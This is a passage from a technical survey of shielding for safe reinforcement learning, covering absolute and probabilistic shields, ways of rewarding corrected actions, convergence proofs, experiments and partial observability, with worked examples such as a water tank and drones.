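The states outside $W$ determine when the shield has to act. Suppose the valve has been closed for some time and the agent wants to open it at level $L$. The valve must then stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level reaches $L + 6$. The automaton treats 99 as the highest safe level, which gives

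$$L + 3 \cdot 2 \le 99 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L \le 93.$$

The valve can close again after three seconds, and the level then cannot rise further. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93.

At the lower end, closing an open valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow. Up to 1 litre can flow out each second, and the lowest safe level is 1, so

$$L - 3 \cdot 1 \ge 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L \ge 4.$$

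Alshiekh and colleagues show the corresponding path through the game. If the agent closes the valve when the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres, the level can fall to between 2 and 3, then to between 1 and 2, and then below 1 before the valve rule allows the agent to reopen the valve. The shield has to block the action because the abstraction allows this outcome, even though the outflow might stop and the level might not fall at all.

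The same arithmetic gives two further limits for a valve that has already kept its setting for three seconds:

| Current setting | Proposed action | Worst case | Allowed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | Rises 6 litres in three steps | 93 or below |
| Open | Stay open | Rises 2 litres in one step | 97 or below |
| Open | Close | Falls 3 litres in three steps | 4 or above |
| Closed | Stay closed | Falls 1 litre in one step | 2 or above |

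A hand-written rule such as "close the valve at 97" would not cover the case in the first row, because a valve opened at 95 could bring the level to 101 before it is allowed to close.

The coarse labels make the shield more restrictive than necessary. The LTL formula permits any level above 0 and below 100, so a shield with access to the exact level could let the valve open at any level below 94 and close at any level above 3. The automaton's ranges remove about one litre at each end.

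### Two places for the shield

A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues call it "preemptive". In game state $g$ with label $l$, it offers the agent the actions

$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g, l) = \{\,a \in \mathcal{A} : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\,\}.$$

A post-shield, which they call "post-posed", acts after the choice. It keeps a safe action and replaces an unsafe one with a fixed alternative $a'$:

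$$a \in \lambda_{\text{pre}}(g, l) \Rightarrow \lambda_{\text{post}}(g, l, a) = a, \qquad a \notin \lambda_{\text{pre}}(g, l) \Rightarrow \lambda_{\text{post}}(g, l, a) = a'.$$

The alternative $a'$ is itself one of the actions in $\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g, l)$.

If the valve is closed and the tank holds 95 litres, the pre-shield offers only "close". The post-shield lets the agent choose "open" but keeps the valve closed. In both cases the shield updates its state with the action that was carried out.

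Both kinds of shield have the same winning region and give the same guarantee. Cano and colleagues use a more general definition, in which a post-shield can return several permitted alternatives instead of a single replacement.

Pre-shields and post-shields differ mainly in what the agent has to support. With a pre-shield, the agent must accept a list of actions that changes from step to step. In effect, it learns in a new MDP without the unsafe actions. A post-shield requires no changes to the agent, so engineers can attach one to an already trained policy.

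### Rewarding a corrected action

Suppose the agent proposes "open", the post-shield executes "close" instead, and the environment returns a reward. The agent can credit this reward to "close", the action executed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for what the agent should learn about "open".

The agent can assign a punishment to the rejected action and so learn that the action is bad in this state without carrying it out. However, nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.

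Alternatively, the agent can give the rejected action the same reward as its replacement. "Open" and "close" then look equally good at 95 litres, because the valve ends up closed either way. An optimal policy may well propose unsafe actions, but this is harmless as long as the shield corrects them.

With either option, the post-shield has to stay on after training. If someone removed it from an agent trained with the second option, the tank could overflow the first time the agent proposed "open" at 95 litres.

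Experiments confirm that agents can become dependent on shields that limit risk. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to play a game against an enemy snake, some with a shield and some without. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield did better than all the agents trained with one, even those that had received a reward of −100 for every blocked action. When every agent played with a shield, their results were similar. The penalized agents may have done worse without a shield because the penalty applied to actions that could lead to a violation later, whereas the unshielded agent experienced the actions that caused a violation immediately.

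*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also describes agents as "overly reliant" on a shield that is suddenly switched off. It proposes fading the shield out by applying it with a probability that decreases over time. The agent then experiences the consequences of some unsafe actions and can learn to avoid them. This gives up the guarantee, so it suits cases where the shield is stricter than necessary and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

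Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways to learn from a corrected action:

| Variant | Action that the agent updates | Reward for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The proposed action | Reward received |
| Penalty | The proposed action | Reward received, minus a penalty if the action was unsafe |
| Safe action | The executed action | Reward received |
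| Both | Both actions, if the proposal was unsafe | As in the penalty and safe-action variants |

The main task was to stabilise a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The penalty variant earned the highest reward, needed the fewest corrections and outperformed the average of the unshielded agents. When the safety mechanism replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, the two variants that update the executed action did worse than the naive variant.

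This result conflicts with the advice of Könighofer and colleagues to tie the reward to the executed action. The best choice probably depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms are designed to learn from actions chosen by their current policy, not by a shield, while off-policy algorithms can learn from any action. The task matters too, since a version without penalties did best in one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested.

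### Ranked actions

Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions $(a^1, \ldots, a^k)$ instead of a single action, to give it more influence over corrections. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and chooses a different one only if every ranked action is unsafe.

A ranking also speeds up learning, because the agent can update several actions in one step. If it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can update those three and the action that the shield chose.

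### Does the agent still converge?

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in an MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these algorithms also converge when used with a shield. They combine the environment and the shield into one product MDP, in which each state pairs an environment state with a shield state. The product is an ordinary MDP, so the existing convergence proofs apply.

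The argument has two conditions. First, the agent must observe the shield's state. In the water tank, the effect of proposing "close" at level 50 depends on how long the valve has been open. If the agent sees only the water level, the same action at the same level sometimes closes the valve and sometimes does not. This condition is unnecessary if the specification is a simple invariant and the shield can read the abstraction's state directly from the latest observation.

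Second, the shield must correct actions by a fixed rule. It may choose the replacement at random, with probabilities that depend on the state and the agent's ranking, but this dependence must not change over time. Otherwise the product would no longer be an MDP, because its transition probabilities would change during training.

The second condition is easy to break by accident. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions a post-shield that replaces an unsafe action with the safe action that has the highest estimated value, to disturb the learned policy as little as possible. These estimates change as the agent learns, so the shield can replace the same unsafe action differently at different points in training. The proof still works if the agent submits a full ranking of its actions, because the rule "take the first safe action in the ranking"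 never changes.

The agent converges to a policy that is optimal only among those the shield permits. An unshielded agent might collect more reward by taking risks. The argument also gives no guarantee for algorithms that lack a convergence proof on ordinary MDPs, such as most neural network methods.

### The two proofs and their premises

A correct shield for a learning agent, like one for a circuit, ensures that every resulting trace satisfies the specification. It must also always leave the agent at least one action.

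The correctness proof shows that a run starting in the winning region $W$ stays there. For every label, each state in $W$ has at least one action that keeps the game in $W$, so the shield always has an action to permit. It permits only such actions, so the run never leaves $W$, where every state is safe. The run can therefore violate the specification only after the environment does something the abstraction doesn't allow, which cannot happen if the abstraction is conservative.

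The guarantee assumes that the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do. Suppose a pressure surge pushes 3 litres per second into the tank. If the agent opens the valve at level 93, which the shield allows, the level can reach 102 before the valve is allowed to close. In the formal construction, the shield also stops blocking actions once the surge begins, because the unexpected rise takes the game to the paradise state, where every action counts as winning. An engineer who wants a fallback for this case has to add it separately.

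The second proof concerns minimum interference. Suppose the shield blocks action $a$ after some trace because, in the game, the environment could then force a violation. Since the specification is a safety property, this violation would occur after finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that is consistent with the trace so far and gives every response allowed by the abstraction a positive probability. Whatever the agent does in this environment, the responses that lead to the violation have a positive probability, so a shield that allowed $a$ would be unsafe there.

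This proof has a different premise, that the shield must work in every environment that fits the abstraction. The shield interferes as little as possible for that whole set of environments, but some of its corrections may be unnecessary in the real one. If the outflow from the real tank never exceeded half a litre per second, the agent could safely close the valve at level 3, but the shield would still prevent it. A more precise abstraction would remove such corrections, but it would require more modelling work and usually a larger game.

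Both proofs concern safety properties. Könighofer and colleagues explain that exploration can sometimes extend the method to liveness properties. For example, a drone that must eventually reach its destination might run out of battery on the way. A shield can block every action that would make the destination unreachable. If the agent also keeps trying each permitted action from time to time, it will eventually arrive. Without such an assumption about the agent, the shield would need a rule for when to force progress.

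### Four experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank:

| Task | Safety rules | Synthesis time | Outcome with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes; no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | No negative rewards; faster learning |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 seconds | No negative rewards; best path found with one setting |
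| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | No crashes; faster learning |
| Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out; do not surface early without divers | Not reported | No violations; similar score |
| Water tank | Level limits and the valve rule | Under 1 second | Same final performance, reached sooner |

In both grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In the smaller one, the shielded agent and an unshielded agent with ordinary penalties reached the highest reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions did not. In the larger one, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it found the best path.

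The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Its shield needed only information about which walls were less than 60 pixels away, and a neural network learned to drive. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

In Seaquest, the agent controlled a submarine and saw only the screen images. The shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's simulator. The test therefore shows that a shield can be combined with an agent that learns from images, but not that a shield could extract the same information from images.

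The 2018 version of the paper replaces Seaquest with a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the agent must visit every field of a maze without meeting a ghost. Synthesis took less than 7 seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode on.

The evidence is stronger for safety than for faster learning. The absence of violations follows from the proof, and the experiments mainly confirm that the implementation works. The only evidence for faster learning is curves of accumulated reward. Alshiekh and colleagues do not state how many runs each curve represents or how many episodes the shield saved. The abstractions were also easy to obtain. In the grid worlds they matched the environment exactly, so these tests do not show how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

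### Integration and scale

In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues describe how to connect shields to current learning algorithms. Two popular algorithms, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield simple to add. If no masked version exists, a post-shield is easier to add. However, a post-shield can slow exploration by overwriting the agent's choices, so Könighofer and colleagues suggest replacing an unsafe action with a similar one or with the agent's second choice.

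Shields usually improve learning performance because the agent spends its time in useful parts of the environment. But a restrictive shield can reduce performance by depriving the agent of experience with unsafe states, which can help it generalise.

The review demonstrates shielding with two delivery drones on a grid. The agent controls one drone, and in the shield's model the other tries to collide with it. In results averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent never had a collision and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. The shielded agent learned faster because the shield prevented collisions, so it had to learn only the delivery.

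Treating the environment as an opponent can also make a shield very cautious. In the review's example, a drone three cells west of a building can already be outside the winning region, because in the game the wind can blow it off course at every step. If no safe action exists from the start, no shield can give an absolute guarantee, and the designer has to relax the requirement.

The size of the game determines whether the method is practical, so designers leave out irrelevant features such as the delivery drone's destination. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may have far more.

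Pranger and Könighofer report that their software Tempest, which computes shields for probabilistic models and games, can handle only small state spaces because it stores every state individually. They add that few reinforcement learning researchers have used shields, partly because the available tools did not fit into their usual software. Their Python library, TempestPy, lets a user add a pre-shield or a post-shield to a standard learning environment with a few lines of code.

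The user still has to provide the environment model and a function that maps each observation to a state in the model. The guarantee depends on this function too, because a shield that receives the wrong state will permit the wrong actions. For a family of grid worlds, TempestPy's companion library generates the model automatically, so the model and environment match by construction. One of these worlds has an opponent that tries to catch the agent. In results averaged over five runs, the agent quickly learned to reach its goal and avoid capture with a shield that allowed no risk, but without a shield it failed to learn an effective way to escape.

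### Explaining what a shield blocks

A computed shield is usually a large table that lists the permitted actions for each state. The table is exact, but it gives an operator no reason for any of its entries. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the table into small decision trees, which lead to an answer through a series of simple questions about the state. The explanations come in three levels:

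1. The first tree classifies the current state. It is safe if every action is acceptable, critical if only some are, dangerous if none are, and unsafe if a violation has already occurred.
2. A second tree explains which actions the shield permits in a critical state, or which action is the least risky in a dangerous one.
3. For a blocked action, a third tree shows how it could lead to a violation even if the agent chose the safest available action at every later step.

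In their example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The operator asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second permits only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows that at its current speed the car would next be at position 5 and would then collide within two steps even if it braked.

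Rieder and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, with a shield that allowed no risk and enforced a distance of 20 metres. The table compares the size of the shield with the number of nodes in the trees. The second-level figures are averages because each group of states has its own tree.

| Highway scenario | Entries in the shield | One tree for the whole shield | First-level tree | Second-level trees |
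|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree instead of a table. Splitting the explanation into levels helps mainly when the car can change its speed. With a fixed speed, a single tree is already about as small as the first-level tree alone. Average tree sizes can also be misleading, since in the scenario with two lanes and variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes while the others are small.

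The trees are small partly because the researchers supplied useful questions, such as whether the car is next to another vehicle or how much distance would remain after braking. In the largest scenario, another question for certain overtaking situations would have made the first tree much smaller, but writing it takes detailed knowledge of the task. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and had not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

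## Shields that limit the probability of a violation

An absolute shield guards even against very unlikely events, so it may leave the agent without a safe action, as with the drone near the building. Könighofer and colleagues give another example, in which sensors and actuators rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, but if the model allows them to fail at every step, the shield has to block almost every action. A probabilistic shield uses a model that includes the probability of each failure, and tolerates a small chance of a violation.

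### Finite horizons

Suppose an agent runs a risk of $p$ at every step, independently of earlier steps. The probability of at least one violation in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.001$, this probability is about 1% after 10 steps, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. It approaches 1 however small $p$ is, unless the agent can eventually stop taking the risk, for example by landing. A shield with a limit of 1% over an infinite run would therefore forbid any risk the agent has to keep taking, making it almost as strict as a shield with an absolute guarantee.

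Designers usually limit the risk over the next $h$ steps instead. Könighofer and colleagues suggest choosing $h$ to match the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues add in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020) that small errors in a model accumulate over a long horizon. A short horizon also makes the computation easier, because the agent can reach fewer states.

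### Two kinds of threshold

The shield of Jansen and colleagues assigns a risk to each action. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation within $h$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe, and $x_0(s) = 0$ for every other state. For the remaining cases,

$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a r_h(s,a).$$

Here $r_h(s,a)$ is the risk of the action, and $\mathcal{P}$ gives the MDP's transition probabilities. A program computes these values for one step, then two steps and so on, in time linear in the number of states, actions and steps.

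The shield then compares the risk with a threshold. An absolute threshold $\lambda$ permits an action if $r_h(s,a) \le \lambda$. A relative threshold $\delta$, between 0 and 1, permits it if

$$\delta \cdot r_h(s,a) \le x_h(s),$$

so the action may be at most $1/\delta$ times as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$ the shield permits only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it permits all of them.

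Suppose three actions have risks of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.2. An absolute threshold of 0.05 permits the first two. A relative threshold of 0.5 permits actions with at most twice the lowest risk, so it permits only the first. In a more dangerous state, the risks might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The absolute threshold now leaves the agent with no permitted action, while the relative one permits the first two.

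Jansen and colleagues prefer a relative threshold because it always allows at least one action. However, it doesn't limit the actual risk. It can also be very strict, because if some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk unless $\delta$ is 0. A shield with an absolute threshold needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action, for states in which every action is too risky.

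Both thresholds use a risk calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still cause a violation with high probability. Calculating the risk for the worst later choices instead would give a guarantee, but the shield might then block every action.

### Pac-Man, a warehouse and a windy city

Jansen and colleagues tested relative thresholds on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in smaller mazes. The dots don't affect safety, so the shield's model leaves them out. This reduced the model of one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. To make the computation feasible, they used a horizon of ten steps, built the shield one state at a time and calculated the risk from each ghost separately. The table shows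 averages over 300 training games.

| Maze and ghosts | Shield computation | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10, three ghosts | 61 minutes | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

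In the largest maze, the shield raised the score but the agent never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the player from being surrounded. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may have contributed, because in a corridor with a ghost at each end, the player could escape either ghost alone but not both.

In the second test, a forklift in a warehouse had to avoid other vehicles. The shield covered only the crossings closest to the crowded exit. The agent completed its task in 16% of runs without a shield, 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

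A strict shield can also keep an agent from making progress. Jansen and colleagues therefore lower $\delta$ when the agent seems stuck and restore it once the agent advances. Changing $\delta$ requires no new computation because the shield stores the risks themselves, but lowering it exposes the agent to more danger whenever the task is difficult.

Könighofer and colleagues used absolute thresholds for a delivery drone in a city where the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. With a horizon of 20 steps, they compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and collected more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0. They flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent. With a threshold of 0, the drone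 had to fly all the way around a building.

### Computing risks during the run

A shield computed in advance has to cover states that the agent may never visit. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by computing risks only for the agent's next decision, while the agent is still carrying out the previous one. For example, a robot that has entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing. The computation has four steps:

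1. Find all the positions that the other agents could have reached by the time the robot arrives at the crossing.
2. Build a small MDP of what could happen from these positions within the horizon.
3. Use a probabilistic model checker to compute the risk of each direction the robot could take.
4. If another agent makes a decision in the meantime and time allows, discard the possibilities this rules out and update the risks.

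In tests on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, every computation took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps. A horizon of 20 steps took less than a second on average and about three seconds in the worst case, but for horizons close to 30 the average exceeded ten seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon because each additional crossing multiplies the number of possible positions.

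With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learning agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent without a shield won 54. In a test with a neural network, a threshold of 0.01 gave slightly worse results than one of 0.5. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was even a slight risk, which gave its opponent time to finish first.

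The method guarantees no upper limit on computation time, so an agent may reach a crossing before the shield is ready. It therefore suits agents that can wait, such as factory robots whose tasks take minutes. An agent that must decide at every step leaves almost no time for the computation.

### Four steps with a total limit of 0.1

None of these shields limits the total risk of a run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which an agent passes through four states, $S_0$ to $S_3$, and chooses action $A$ or $B$ in each. Action $A$ is always safe, while $B$ causes a violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes the agent to the next state. The probability of a violation within the four steps must not exceed 0.1, so an agent that does not randomise may choose $B$ at most once.

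Suppose the agent chose $B$ in $S_0$ and nothing went wrong. In $S_1$ it proposes $B$ again. If it chose $A$ from then on, its risk from this point would be 0.1, so a shield with an absolute threshold of 0.1 permits $B$. The same reasoning applies in $S_2$ and $S_3$. An agent that chooses $B$ every time has a total risk of

$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.3439,$$

more than three times the limit. At each step, the shield ensures only that the agent could still keep its future risk within the limit, not that it will.

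The shield could instead block $B$ in $S_1$ because the agent used up its permitted risk in $S_0$, and the total risk would then be 0.1. Könighofer and colleagues argue against this because it restricts the agent for a danger that has already passed. They add that such strategies tend to be conservative and hard to compute. A shield could also block $B$ everywhere, but in other environments the same rule might block every action even though safe policies exist. They therefore choose the shield that considers only future risk.

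The choice depends on whether the limit applies to each decision or to the whole run. If it applies to each decision, past risks are irrelevant. But if an operator sends out 1,000 drones and accepts 100 crashes, a shield that allows about 344 crashes is too permissive, and the operator needs one that tracks the risk already taken.

### Making the remaining risk part of the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number $q$ to each state. This "safety level" is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. The run starts with $q = p$, the limit for the whole run. Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. When the agent chooses an action $a$, it also assigns a safety level $\alpha(s')$ to each possible next state, under two conditions:

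$$\alpha(s') \ge \beta(s'), \qquad \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s') \le q.$$

The agent can therefore assign only levels that are achievable, and their average, weighted by probability, cannot exceed the current level.

In the thought experiment, the unsafe state has $\beta = 1$. If the agent chooses $B$ in $S_0$ with $q = 0.1$, the second condition becomes $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9\,\alpha(S_1) \le 0.1$. $\alpha(S_1)$ must therefore be 0, so the agent has to choose $A$ from then on.

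If the limit were 0.2, the agent could choose $B$ in $S_0$ and still have a safety level of $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.111$ in $S_1$. This is enough to choose $B$ again, which leaves about 0.012 in $S_2$. The agent can use the remainder by choosing $B$ in $S_2$ with a probability of about 0.12, which brings its total risk to exactly 0.2.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the current state and safety level stays within the limit, so the guarantee holds both during and after training. They also prove that, if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy in the extended model is the best of all policies that respect the limit. In practice $\beta$ is approximated, and the approximation must be an upper bound. Ordinary value iteration approaches $\beta$ from below and could make a state look safer than it is, so they use a variant that also computes an upper bound.

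The experiments covered six environments, with limits on the probability of a violation between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest environment was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned almost the maximum reward in the four grid worlds. Two established methods without a shield also learned to respect the limit but earned much less reward. The shielded agent learned more slowly than an unshielded one, especially in a task where the shortest path led straight towards lava and the safe path was a detour.

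The limit applies to each run separately, so a limit of 0.01 still allows ten violations on average over 1,000 training runs. The method has no fixed horizon, so it works only if some policy can keep the risk of the whole run below the limit. It also requires exact knowledge of the safety-relevant probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar extended state but learns to estimate the risk, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

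### An impossibility result

An absolute shield can guarantee safety without changing any safe policy. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that this is impossible in general when the limit on the probability of a violation is strictly between 0 and 1. They define a shield as a function that takes the history of a run and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to carry out. The proposal can be random, such as "take $A$ or $B$ with equal probability".

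The proof uses only five states. A robot enters one of two rooms, left or right, each with probability 0.5. In both rooms it can choose between a harmless action and one that always causes a violation. The probability of a violation must be at most 0.5. A policy that chooses the harmful action only in the left room satisfies this limit, as does one that chooses it only in the right room, but a policy that chooses it in both rooms always causes a violation.

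Suppose the robot is in the left room and proposes the harmful action. The history doesn't show what it would have done in the right room. If the shield permits the harmful action in both rooms, the total risk can reach 1. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. An absolute shield avoids this dilemma because a single branch that leads to a violation makes a policy unsafe, whatever happens on the others.

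The safety levels of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are consistent with this result. They require the agent to divide the permitted risk between the two rooms before it enters one. It can assign a level of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse. However, such a shield does not work with an ordinary agent that only outputs actions.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

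Heck and colleagues therefore study shields with one strong guarantee and one weaker one. Their optimistic shield counts the extra risk that the agent has taken along the observed path. On all other branches, it assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible. Let $r(s,a)$ and $x(s)$ be the risks defined earlier, but without a time limit, and let $\Pr(k)$ be the probability of following the observed path to step $k$. For an agent that does not randomise, the shield permits a choice at step $t$ if

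$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(k)\,\bigl(r(s_k,a_k) - x(s_k)\bigr) \le \lambda - x(s_0).$$

In the thought experiment, choosing $B$ in $S_0$ adds 0.1 to the total risk, which uses up the whole limit. Choosing it again in $S_1$ would add $0.9 \cdot 0.1 = 0.09$, so the shield blocks it. But in the two-room example, the harmful action adds $0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.5$ in either room. The shield permits it in both, so the total risk is 1.

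The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent follows the most dangerous policy on the other branches. It measures how much safer the agent has been than this policy, and permits extra risk only once the margin is large enough. In the thought experiment, the most dangerous policy has a risk of 0.344. After three safe actions the remaining risk is at most 0.1, so the shield permits $B$ only in $S_3$.

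A saturated shield keeps every agent within the limit and cannot permit any additional policy without losing this guarantee. In the example with two rooms, one saturated shield permits the harmful action only on the left and another permits it only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but give no algorithm that computes one directly. The last column of the table shows what each shield permits if an agent proposes $B$ at every step of the thought experiment.

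| Shield | Keeps every agent within the limit? | Leaves every policy within the limit unchanged? | Actions and total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold of 0.1 | No | No | B, B, B, B: 0.344 |
| Relative threshold, $\delta > 0$ | No | No | A, A, A, A: 0 |
| Safest actions only | Yes | Only if the limit is 0 | A, A, A, A: 0 |
| Optimistic | No | Yes | B, A, A, A: 0.1 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | No | A, A, A, B: 0.1 |
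| Saturated | Yes | No, but no safe shield permits more | Depends on the shield |

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield by starting with one that permits only the safest actions. They then go through a log of situations and proposed choices, and permit each choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order of the log matters because useless risky choices early on can use up the permitted risk.

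An online version builds the log while the agent runs, but it updates the shield only between runs. Updating the shield during a run would break the guarantee. In the example with two rooms, whichever room the robot was in, the shield would have no record of risk in the other and so could permit the harmful action.

The experiments covered a slippery corridor, the power management of a battery-operated device and two drone deliveries. The results below are for an agent that ignored safety, with a limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the risk with the shield and the share of proposed actions the shield permitted. In this test, the relative shield limited the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk, not their ratio.

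| Task | Risk without a shield | Safest actions only | Relative | Built online | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 94% | 0.125; 97% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% | 0.097; 91% |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone, 87,000 states | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

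The relative shield blocked nothing in two tasks and broke the limit in both. In the larger drone task, it permitted more than the guaranteed shields did and stayed within the limit, though its construction did not ensure that it would. The pessimistic shield was too strict to be useful, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the relative shield.

Shields that ignored the history were often stricter than those that used it. In the smaller drone task, the shield that ignored the history permitted 24% of actions, compared with 66% for the one that used it. In the power management task, however, the shield that ignored the history permitted slightly more.

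The shield that learned online was the slowest, handling at least 700 decisions per second, compared with at least 2,200 for the shield that permitted only the safest actions. The shields built from logs or online needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most tasks, a shield built from a log was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 additions. All these guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are exact.

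### Probabilistic logic shields

All the shields above either permit or reject a proposed choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that instead adjusts the probabilities of actions, making safer ones more likely to be chosen. The designer writes the safety rules as a probabilistic logic program, in which facts can hold with some probability. For example, the program might include the rule that driving forward into an obstacle causes a crash, while a noisy sensor gives a probability of 0.8 that an obstacle is ahead. From the rules and these probabilities, the shield calculates how likely each action is to be safe.

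Suppose the agent would drive forward or turn left with equal probability. Turning left is always safe, while driving forward is safe with probability 0.2. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of being safe gives 0.1 for driving forward and 0.5 for turning left. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives new probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6. The risk of a crash at this step falls from 0.4 to about 0.13.

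The calculation is differentiable, so a learning algorithm can determine how a small change in the policy would affect the shielded behaviour. The shield therefore works with common algorithms for training neural networks, including proximal policy optimization. But reweighting does not limit the total risk. If the agent faced the same choice ten times, its chance of crashing at least once would be about 76%.

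## Shields without a complete environment model

The shields for learning agents need a model of how the environment responds, and they need the current state in that model. A robot in an unfamiliar building may lack both, because it sees only the room it is in and perhaps nobody has measured how well its wheels grip a wet floor. Researchers have adapted shields to many such gaps in information. Some of these shields keep an absolute guarantee under extra conditions, while others only make violations less frequent.

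### States seen only in part

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors and doesn't know which one leads to a staircase that it would fall down. Whichever door has the stairs, the other is safe, but neither door is safe in both cases, so the robot has to look before going through one.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues model such problems as partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives an observation instead of the full state. Their shield tracks the set $B$ of all states that fit the observations so far. After an action $a$ and an observation $z$, the new set is

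$$B' = \{\,s' : s' \text{ can produce } z \text{ and } \mathcal{P}(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B\,\}.$$

The shield permits $a$ only if every set of states that could result is winning, meaning that a single policy keeps the agent safe whichever state in the set is the true one. In the robot's case, the shield blocks both doors but permits looking. After the robot looks, the set contains one state, and the shield permits the safe door.

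The update depends only on which transitions are possible, so the shield doesn't need their probabilities. For a rule that only forbids bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen, as a conservative abstraction does, but it must include every transition that can happen. If the agent must also be certain to reach a goal, the model needs exactly the right transitions, because its only route to the goal could depend on one that never happens.

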